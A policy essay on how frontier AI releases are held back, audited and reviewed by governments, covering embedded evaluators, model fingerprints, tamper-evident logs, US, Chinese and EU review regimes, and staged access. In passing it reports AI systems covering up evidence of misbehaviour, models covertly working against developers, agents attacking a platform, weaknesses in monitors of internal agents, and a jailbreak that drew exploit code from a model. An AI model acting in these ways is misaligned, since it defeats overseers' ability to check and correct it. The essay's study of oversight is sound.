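A company would find the longer wait harder to accept, because a delay of 3.5 to 5 months might erase its whole lead over an American competitor that did not follow the rule. This explains why Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days as a law but has adopted only 14 at Anthropic. A law would bind American competitors equally but not Chinese ones, and the same delay could use up much of a six-to-twelve-month lead over them. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does, particularly if the question is whether China would go on to push the frontier much further itself. He also notes that the United States has other ways to slow China's progress. If he is right, the United States could accept a legal wait of 60 to 90 days even without an agreement with China. The nine-month rule would be much harder to sustain unilaterally.

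### Should developers pause instead?

Lifland supports waiting periods but thinks AI research and development should be paused as soon as possible, with the time used to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race ahead, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. In his view, making the risk very small requires many years, and no one is a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent system. A waiting period that delays the main milestones by a few months cannot provide that much time.

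Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from the technology, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain why he is confident in safety or why he assumes he would notice if he were wrong. thezvi also wants Amodei to say whether he would want a pause if every relevant country joined it.

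Amodei and Lifland disagree mostly about how hard alignment is, and a waiting rule cannot settle that. If Amodei is right, a few extra months may be enough to find and correct the faults that matter. Even if Lifland is right that they are not enough, a government that wanted a longer slowdown could lengthen a waiting period already in law. From Lifland's point of view, the rule would do harm only if politicians treated it as sufficient and stopped working on an international agreement.

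## What outsiders can verify

A developer usually sets its own waiting period, runs the tests, grants the clearance and publishes the only account of all three. For example, the public knows about the 24-hour hold on Mythos Preview from Anthropic's own description. Nothing suggests that the description is false, but outsiders would need access to the company's internal records and staff to check it.

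### What there is to check

An auditor would have to establish:

- which snapshot the developer held back, and whether staff later used that snapshot or a different one;
- when the hold began and ended;
- that nobody outside the testing group used the model in between;
- that the tests ran on that snapshot, with any failures still in the record;
- that the clearance team made its recommendation before the decision, and that the evidence could have changed the outcome.

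The first four leave traces in computer systems. The last is harder to verify, because a signed recommendation can exist even if the company's leaders had already settled on a launch date. To find out whether they had, an auditor has to talk to staff privately or read what they wrote to each other at the time.

An auditor can use a model fingerprint to confirm a model's identity and, in part, its dates. Under annawang's proposal for a compulsory testing period, a developer would file this fingerprint, a hash of the model's weights, with an auditor. Changing a single weight would produce a different fingerprint, and nobody can work out the weights from it, so the developer gives away no secrets. Suppose the auditor receives the fingerprint on 1 March and, on 15 March, computes the same one from the model that staff are using. That exact model must have existed for at least 14 days.

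The matching fingerprint doesn't prove that anybody waited, because it would be the same if staff had started using the model on 2 March. It also doesn't show that anyone tested the model, or that the company has no second model that it never filed. Developers often compress a model's weights before running it at scale, which changes the fingerprint, so the auditor would need both the original and compressed files and a way to repeat the conversion.

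To rule out early use, the auditor needs logs that nobody can change without detection. Each entry can include the fingerprint of the entry before it, so that altering an old one breaks the chain, and the developer can send the auditor the latest fingerprint every day. This method cannot reveal use that the software never recorded. The logs also need protection from both the model and the staff. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and it recommended treating the tools that record the systems' activity as critical to security.

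### METR inside Anthropic

Outside evaluators used to test models rather than the companies that built them. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR's early work with Anthropic and OpenAI consisted of informal trials, without formal arrangements or commitments on access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) promised to give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. They would verify that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. He cited the precedent of banking supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

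Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because it fears leaks, as the evaluators may also work for other companies. The article adds that Anthropic generally tries to share it, after internal approval, when there is a strong enough reason. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

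Anthropic's employees may share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, except in restricted categories, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). METR can publish its own assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them but can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

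These terms would let METR check a hold properly. Its team could watch the hold as it happened, talk to the testers and publish the dates, without needing customer data or architecture details.

METR's study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows how much redactions can limit what outsiders can verify. ETV Bharat reported that the study was separate from the embedded programme. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) points out that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the key evidence, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. The embedded team's redaction terms are narrower, but they won't be properly tested until METR wants to publish something that Anthropic regards as a trade secret.

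Outsiders also learned from that study roughly when Anthropic had finished training three models they could not use, according to The Indian Express. Such dates are too vague to confirm a 14-day wait, but they would disprove a company's claim to have nothing newer than its public models.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He noted that large banks get teams of resident examiners, and he expects METR's six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He is probably right about auditing the whole company, but checking a single hold involves one snapshot, a few sets of logs and perhaps a dozen tests. Small teams have also found real faults when the task was narrow. In March 2026 METR reported that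 one employee, in three weeks, had found several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents.

A larger team might be hard to assemble. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, yet its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

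### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro, OpenAI said the assessments also supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the US government and AI companies. The terms of the four agreements differ considerably, as the announcements quoted by thezvi show.

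| Assessor | What it will examine | What it may see | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect this | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | OpenAI chooses which staff it may speak to |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | The first phase covers only that run, and a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
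| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents and some researchers | It cannot publish results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Internal models and systems | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

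Apollo's agreement is the most detailed. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports, including a list of questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

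Employees' statements fall under a stricter rule. Apollo can publish information from a conversation only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that colleagues had started using a model a day before its hold ended, Apollo would have to find this in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it before publishing it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could disclose the refusal and its effect on the conclusions, but not what the engineer had said.

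Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second, of about eight weeks, in early 2027, which would include information on how test results inform decisions to release a model. None of the four comes closer than this to examining a clearance. thezvi objects that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job. Outsiders could therefore learn a good deal from all the resulting reports about how OpenAI's models behave and still not know whether the company had kept to a hold.

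### The dispute over access

Critics argue that these terms fall well short of Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, its team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

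Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. It also reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and asking colleagues why they had to negotiate after what Altman had promised. According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently fired Balesni and two other researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration. The three researchers may hold a grudge, but the published terms contain the main restrictions they object to.

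OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and they have a process for getting statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors had deep access to the tools and models that matter most for testing key safety claims.

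The reply is a fair defence of the agreements as a pilot, and thezvi also welcomes them as one. But the reply doesn't show that OpenAI has kept the promise, because an ordinary employee can talk to colleagues without needing a list of approved names. For checking a hold, the restriction on staff matters more than limits on models or data, because the person most likely to know about a skipped test may be someone management would rather leave off the list.

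How much outsiders can verify also depends on their time on site. Mother Jones reports that two METR employees and another researcher had a total of six days at OpenAI to investigate after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much less reliable than human researchers' judgement.

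The companies also choose their own evaluators, which experts quoted by Reuters consider a threat to independence. The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying one such evaluator, Goodfire, for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but thezvi still thinks its work for OpenAI looks a lot like contract work.

### When the public learned about Mythos Preview

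Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and the system card appeared on 7 April. For those six weeks, the public had no account of the 24-hour hold or the early versions' faults, so outsiders could not question whether the hold was long enough until it was too late to affect the decision.

Anthropic had another opportunity to disclose Mythos Preview in its February risk report. Its safety policy requires regular risk reports covering all public models and any internal model that the company determines could pose significant risks beyond those of its public ones. Anthropic appears to have published the February report on the day that staff got access to Mythos Preview, but the report's section on automated research covers only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, according to METR (2026).

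The argument for including Mythos Preview is that Anthropic had just held it back for fear that it might damage the company's own systems, which sounds like a significant additional risk. But the policy leaves that judgment to Anthropic, whose team had that day finished a review that found no coherent misaligned goals. A company trying to keep the model out of the report could have avoided any ambiguity by delaying internal use by a day, though the matching dates do look suspicious. The rule itself is more likely the problem, because if a report covers only the models in use when it appears, a stronger model can enter internal use the next morning and go undisclosed until the next report.

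METR published its outside review of the automated research section even later, on 8 May, when staff had been using Mythos Preview for ten weeks. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal tests and a staff survey, and that METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to exclude it. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), by contrast, the reviewers had both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so they could see what was withheld from the public.

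A comment under *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, an older post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that once ten people at a company can use a model, at least one person at METR should have access too. Under that rule, an evaluator would have had access to Mythos Preview by 24 February at the latest, and possibly during the hold if the testing group was large enough.

### What the law requires

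California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they review risks and safeguards before they deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. They must also publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model, but the law defines deployment as making the model available to others, so internal use does not require a report.

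A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request. A model that staff start using just after one summary could go unmentioned for three months, twice as long as Mythos Preview did. However, the law forbids materially false statements about how a developer follows its framework, so a company that wrote its holds into the framework would risk a penalty for claiming a hold that never happened.

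New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, broadly follows California's approach but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

In the European Union, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold for systemic risk, which can happen during training. Developers that have signed the code of practice must also send the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards, normally by the time the model goes on the market. They publish a summary only if the public needs one to assess or reduce those risks.

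None of these rules requires a developer to tell the public when its staff began using a new model or how long it held the model back.

### What should stay secret

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. A list of weaknesses in a company's monitoring would help people evade it, and training details could help competitors move faster. Published tests also lose their value because later models may be trained on them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes ways to prevent this. The industry group MLCommons keeps reserve sets of prompts to rotate through its safety benchmark, and Google DeepMind researchers have described a test in which Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. Auditors may therefore also need to withhold some information from the developer.

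Most of these objections concern publication and apply less to showing an auditor the same material. Sharing it still carries some risk because thieves may also target the auditor. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. METR lets its researchers see transcripts only from the models they are authorised to study, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026).

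A reasonable division might look like this:

| Information | For the auditor | For everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of the hold | As it starts and ends | When it ends |
| Model fingerprint | When the hold starts | When it ends |
| Usage logs | In full | Whether the auditor found any barred use |
| Test results | All of them, including failed attempts | A summary that includes the failures |
| Test prompts | In full, except where another evaluator keeps them private | Only after the tests are retired |
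| Clearance record | In full, with names and dissent | The decision, its conditions and whether anyone dissented |
| Weaknesses in safeguards | Immediately | After repair |
| Training methods | Where a safety question depends on them | Not required |

The dates are the easiest item to publish because they show competitors that a new model exists and roughly when it was ready, but not how to build one.

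### Could anyone check Anthropic's November delay?

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January. The blog Tech Trenches asked how anyone outside the company would know. Outsiders had not seen the original date and would not see training begin, and Anthropic alone would decide when its safety work was good enough. The blog makes a similar complaint about the 14-day wait before a new model may work on its successors. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge which research counts as safety work, but he does not say that anyone checks the 14 days or records which jobs used the new model.

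Tech Trenches also found the best public evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to better protect its weights against theft. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the blog accepts that the company did postpone something. The filing also shows that Anthropic made the decision at least five weeks before the essay, so it did not invent the delay for the essay. But the filing gives no original start date, and the public has only the company's word for how long the delay is.

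METR's embedded team is better placed to find out. It had been inside Anthropic since mid-October, and verifying commitments like this one is part of the role Amodei proposed for embedded evaluators, which he now wants to write into law. The team would need to see the earlier training schedule and the records of which jobs ran on the company's computers. METR could answer the blog's main question with a short statement that Anthropic had planned the run for November and had not started it by January, which would reveal nothing about the model.

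## When a government must agree first

Unlike an outside evaluator, who can only warn the public about a model, a government can stop its release. In 2026 the United States, China and the European Union each had some way of examining a model before or around its release, but differed on whether the developer had to wait for an answer.

| Arrangement | What triggers it | Who examines | How long it takes | Does it bind? | What follows a refusal |
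|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary review | The model's hacking ability crosses a classified threshold | Federal officials | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | No | The order sets no penalty |
| US export control | Officials decide that foreign access threatens national security | The Commerce Department | No fixed time; 18 days in Anthropic's case | Yes | Foreign nationals may not use the model |
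| China's filing system | A public service could influence public opinion | The developer, then internet regulators | No fixed time for the assessment | Yes | The service may not open |
| EU code of practice | The model may pose systemic risk | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | The report is normally due by release | Signing is voluntary, but the law behind the code binds | Officials can restrict the model after release |

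### The American order of June 2026

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

The order also directed officials to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". It can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence or permit.

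The 30 days come before the limited release, and the order doesn't limit the time between that release and the general one, so a developer could follow the framework and still wait much longer than a month to reach the public. The lobbying firm BGR reports in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that an earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. In *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, thezvi welcomed the cut to 30 because 90 days is longer than a product cycle.

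Government testing before release was already routine for some companies. AI Law Wiki's *CAISI Agreements Expand to Google, Microsoft, xAI* (2026) records that CAISI, the American testing centre, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. The order added a formal threshold and a government role in choosing the first customers.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, to everyone, and Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a few cybersecurity partners. Before the launch, Anthropic's staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers together spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable's safeguards.

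At 5:21 pm on 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. But Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users.

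This was a binding order, separate from the voluntary framework that officials were still designing. The marketing agency Digital Applied (2026) describes it as an "is informed" restriction, meaning that the Commerce Department tells a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Wilfully breaching export controls is a crime, whereas a company that ignores a voluntary review loses some goodwill. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. A developer with such controls could at least have continued serving its American users.

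The directive gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested older and weaker models and found that several could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If that is right, the Amazon method gave attackers nothing new. But these are Anthropic's tests of its own product, and the government's side of the argument is not public.

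Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, and reported that it blocked the Amazon method in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, and on 30 June, after 18 days, it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including those abroad.

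Anthropic also promised designated government partners expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with help from its technical staff. Government testers had already tried to break Fable's safeguards before the launch. Their tests produced evidence but no decision that Anthropic could rely on, and the company still received an order three days after the launch.

### GPT-5.6

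OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when it learned it could not launch the model as planned. According to The Information's *Salesforce Employees Worry Over Anthropic’s Invasion of Slack*, Sam Altman told staff in the last week of June that the government wanted a limited preview first, and wrote in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The request came out of conversations with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

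The preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved them, and that OpenAI had expected to stagger the release but not to need approval for each customer. OpenAI's own announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, describes them only as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean only that OpenAI sent a list. Altman's memo supports Axios' report that the government approved the companies.

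CAISI tested the model further while OpenAI met officials. On 7 July a source confirmed to Axios that the government had given OpenAI approval (*Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. It had also used the preview to check whether its safeguards stopped misuse without blocking too much ordinary work. Altman described the talks with officials as collaborative and said that OpenAI had changed many things after them, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). He did not describe the changes, so outsiders cannot tell how serious a fault the delay exposed, if any.

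### How voluntary was it?

Formally, OpenAI could have refused. The June order contains no penalty, and Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory system without a statute. But Techopedia reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Altman to warn him against a public release without prior approval. Lutnick's department had imposed export controls on OpenAI's main competitor two weeks earlier, so Altman had reason to take the warning seriously.

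Commentators with different politics concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) described the export controls as an implicit threat to every future frontier model. "Licensing" slightly overstates it, because applicants for a license know what standard they must meet and can usually appeal, while OpenAI had no published standard to meet and no formal decision to appeal against. The export power was a greater threat to OpenAI than the June order, and the government would still have that power if it withdrew the order.

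### An unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by early August and did not publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Its reported contents come from people briefed at the White House on 4 August, whom Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) cites:

- It covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" clearly.
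- During the 30-day review, employees have only limited access to the model, which stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part, rather than one agency.
- The government wants a version as close to public release as possible.

The last point is sensible, because a test of an early snapshot may be a poor guide to the version that users get. The limit on employees could matter even more. If it applies to the developer's staff, the review also delays internal deployment by a month, far longer than the 24 hours that Anthropic held back Mythos Preview.

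The framework does not cover open models, whose weights anyone can download. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials had told the industry they were considering extending it to these models. The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds because a developer cannot recall published weights, so a check before release matters most for open models. The best defence is that open models have usually been less capable than the leading closed ones.

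Smaller developers objected to the framework's secrecy, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). A company that has seen the rules can design its tests and launch schedule around them, while a smaller competitor that has not seen them may not know whether its model is covered. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that by September a coalition from the left and right was asking the White House to publish the framework. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it.

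A government can publish the framework without publishing the hacking tests. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a simpler screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether the review applies to them.

The White House Accord of September 2026 deals with companies' internal controls, so it did not make the review binding. At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of these milestones requires a company to get government agreement before releasing a model.

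### China's filing system

China has had binding rules since August 2023, when its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect. A developer must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator before opening a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers most public chatbots. The measures exempt research and internal use that does not serve the Chinese public, so they do not delay use by a developer's own staff.

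The developer tests its model first, either itself or through a contractor, and submits the results. The provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, reviews them and can test the model before passing the case to the national office. A technical standard of February 2024, known as TC260-003, sets quotas and pass rates:

| Test | Questions to prepare | Minimum sample | Required result |
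|---|---|---|---|
| Content of answers | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The last test stops a developer from passing by making its chatbot refuse every sensitive question. Its questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, which the chatbot has to discuss in an approved way. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

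The standard lists 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination, privacy breaches and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. It mostly covers what the model tells people, whereas the American review covers what the model can do to computer systems. Passing the content test also reveals little about rare faults, since a chatbot that gave an unacceptable answer to one question in twelve would normally pass.

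Under China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, officials have 30 working days to register a complete algorithm filing, but the 2023 measures set no deadline for the security assessment. Baidu showed its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users on 16 March 2023 and opened it to everyone five and a half months later, on 31 August. Part of the wait was because the government was still writing the rules. A service that is refused clearance cannot open, and the regulator can suspend one that opened without it.

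### The European code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists staged access as an optional safeguard. Its examples are limiting an API to vetted users, widening access as monitoring results come in, and not offering the weights for download at first. A developer that signs the code also agrees to decide in advance what level of systemic risk is acceptable, and to restrict, delay or withdraw a model that exceeds it.

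Signatories must also give their reasons for releasing the model in the report they send to the EU's AI Office. The AI Office does not have to approve the report, and the developer can launch without waiting for a reply. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can later demand information, test the model itself, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

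The European approach causes no delay when a model is safe, and the report helps officials respond sooner if something goes wrong. But if the harm is quick and irreversible, such as a leak of weights or a large cyberattack, an order to withdraw the model comes too late.

### Certifying models like aircraft

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argued that the United States should regulate frontier models the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Cars, aircraft and drugs are essential to a modern economy but can kill many people if badly designed, so governments require tests and can ground or recall them. He thought AI had reached the same point.

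Under his proposal, a qualified third party would have to test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only because of those risks. Either a public agency or private organisations inspected by the government could run the tests.

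Amodei opposed rules this strict in 2023 and 2024. Nobody knew then what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, and he feared that a law would produce paperwork and miss the real problems. He changed his mind largely because Mythos Preview showed that the cyber risk was real. His argument therefore depends on whether testers now know enough to set a standard.

Government officials who approve AI releases know less than aviation inspectors do. An inspector certifies a fixed design against failures that engineers have studied for decades, while an AI developer may change its model every few weeks, and each generation can behave in new ways. The Fable case shows how difficult an approval standard would be to write. Anthropic believes that no developer can yet make a model immune to every jailbreak (a technique for getting past its safeguards), so a rule that blocked a model after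 one successful jailbreak would block every model.

Anthropic is drafting a graded standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon method would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same things. A standard like this would make decisions more predictable, but a government should have its own experts review it before adopting it, because it would apply to the companies writing it.

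Certification would also help developers, because a certificate would record which snapshot the government had examined and which weaknesses it had accepted. If officials later wanted to withdraw the model, they would have to cite something new. Anthropic had no such protection in June. It responded to the directive by asking for a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", while accepting that the government should be able to block unsafe models.

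### Who chooses the customers?

Altman's objection was narrower. He wrote on X that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea" but that he did not like "the government picking the customers", according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reported that after the clearance he called government testing good as long as the process is understandable.

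One argument for having officials approve each customer is that the choice of customers is the main safeguard if the danger is misuse by skilled attackers. Somebody has to choose them in any limited release, and officials may know better than OpenAI which power companies and hospitals are most exposed. But officials could use that knowledge without approving customers one at a time. They could publish criteria, let the developer apply them, and check the list afterwards.

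Approval by name also makes favouritism easy. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly giving one political party's national committee early access before an election, or holding back a model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. The centre accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But Anthropic was already fighting the Defense Department in court over being designated a "supply chain risk", and without published reasons it cannot show whether that dispute affected the June directive. The centre wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

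### Defenders and foreign users

OpenAI argued that government control of access should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, companies, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It judged GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at carrying out complete attacks. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a working attack by itself. If OpenAI was right, each week of delay hurt defenders more than attackers.

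The June order is meant to address this problem by giving some defenders access before the public. It mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. A limited release can help defence if the early partners are the organisations most at risk or the people who repair widely used software. Twenty companies cannot include many of either, and OpenAI did not name the companies.

Foreign users have less protection. The export directive excluded them completely, and its terms would have excluded most of the staff of Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards. Under the voluntary framework, it is unclear whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner, or whether a developer may share a model with one during the review. An ally whose banks run the same software as American banks could then face attackers using the new model before its own defenders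 had seen it.

### Too few examiners

A required review can be only as quick and thorough as its examiners. The American centre that tested GPT-5.6, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the centre had no permanent leader, had lost staff and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said it had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which critics fear could politicise its findings. Others thought closer ties to the president might bring it more money.

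Altman called the government's technical abilities "impressive", but he said so on the day it let him launch his product. Anthropic's offer of staff and computing power would relieve the shortage but make the examiners depend on a company they examine. If a small centre had a legal duty to approve every frontier model before release, it would have to delay safe models or approve some without examining them properly. Amodei's option of licensed private testers would add people more quickly, although the government would still need its own experts to inspect the testers.

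A binding system would need an act of Congress. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants oversight in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned", as Nolan reported. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs to pass. Overriding a presidential veto would be much harder, because it takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. After the November elections the Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives. Even if all of them voted for the bill, an override would need 11 more senators and as many as 40 more representatives.

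## Opening access in steps

Once a model is approved for external release, the developer can plan to widen access in steps, from a few testers to everyone, and watch each step for faults that would do more damage at the next one.

### What to open first

| What widens | First step | Later steps |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | Hundreds or a few thousand | Tens of thousands, then everyone |
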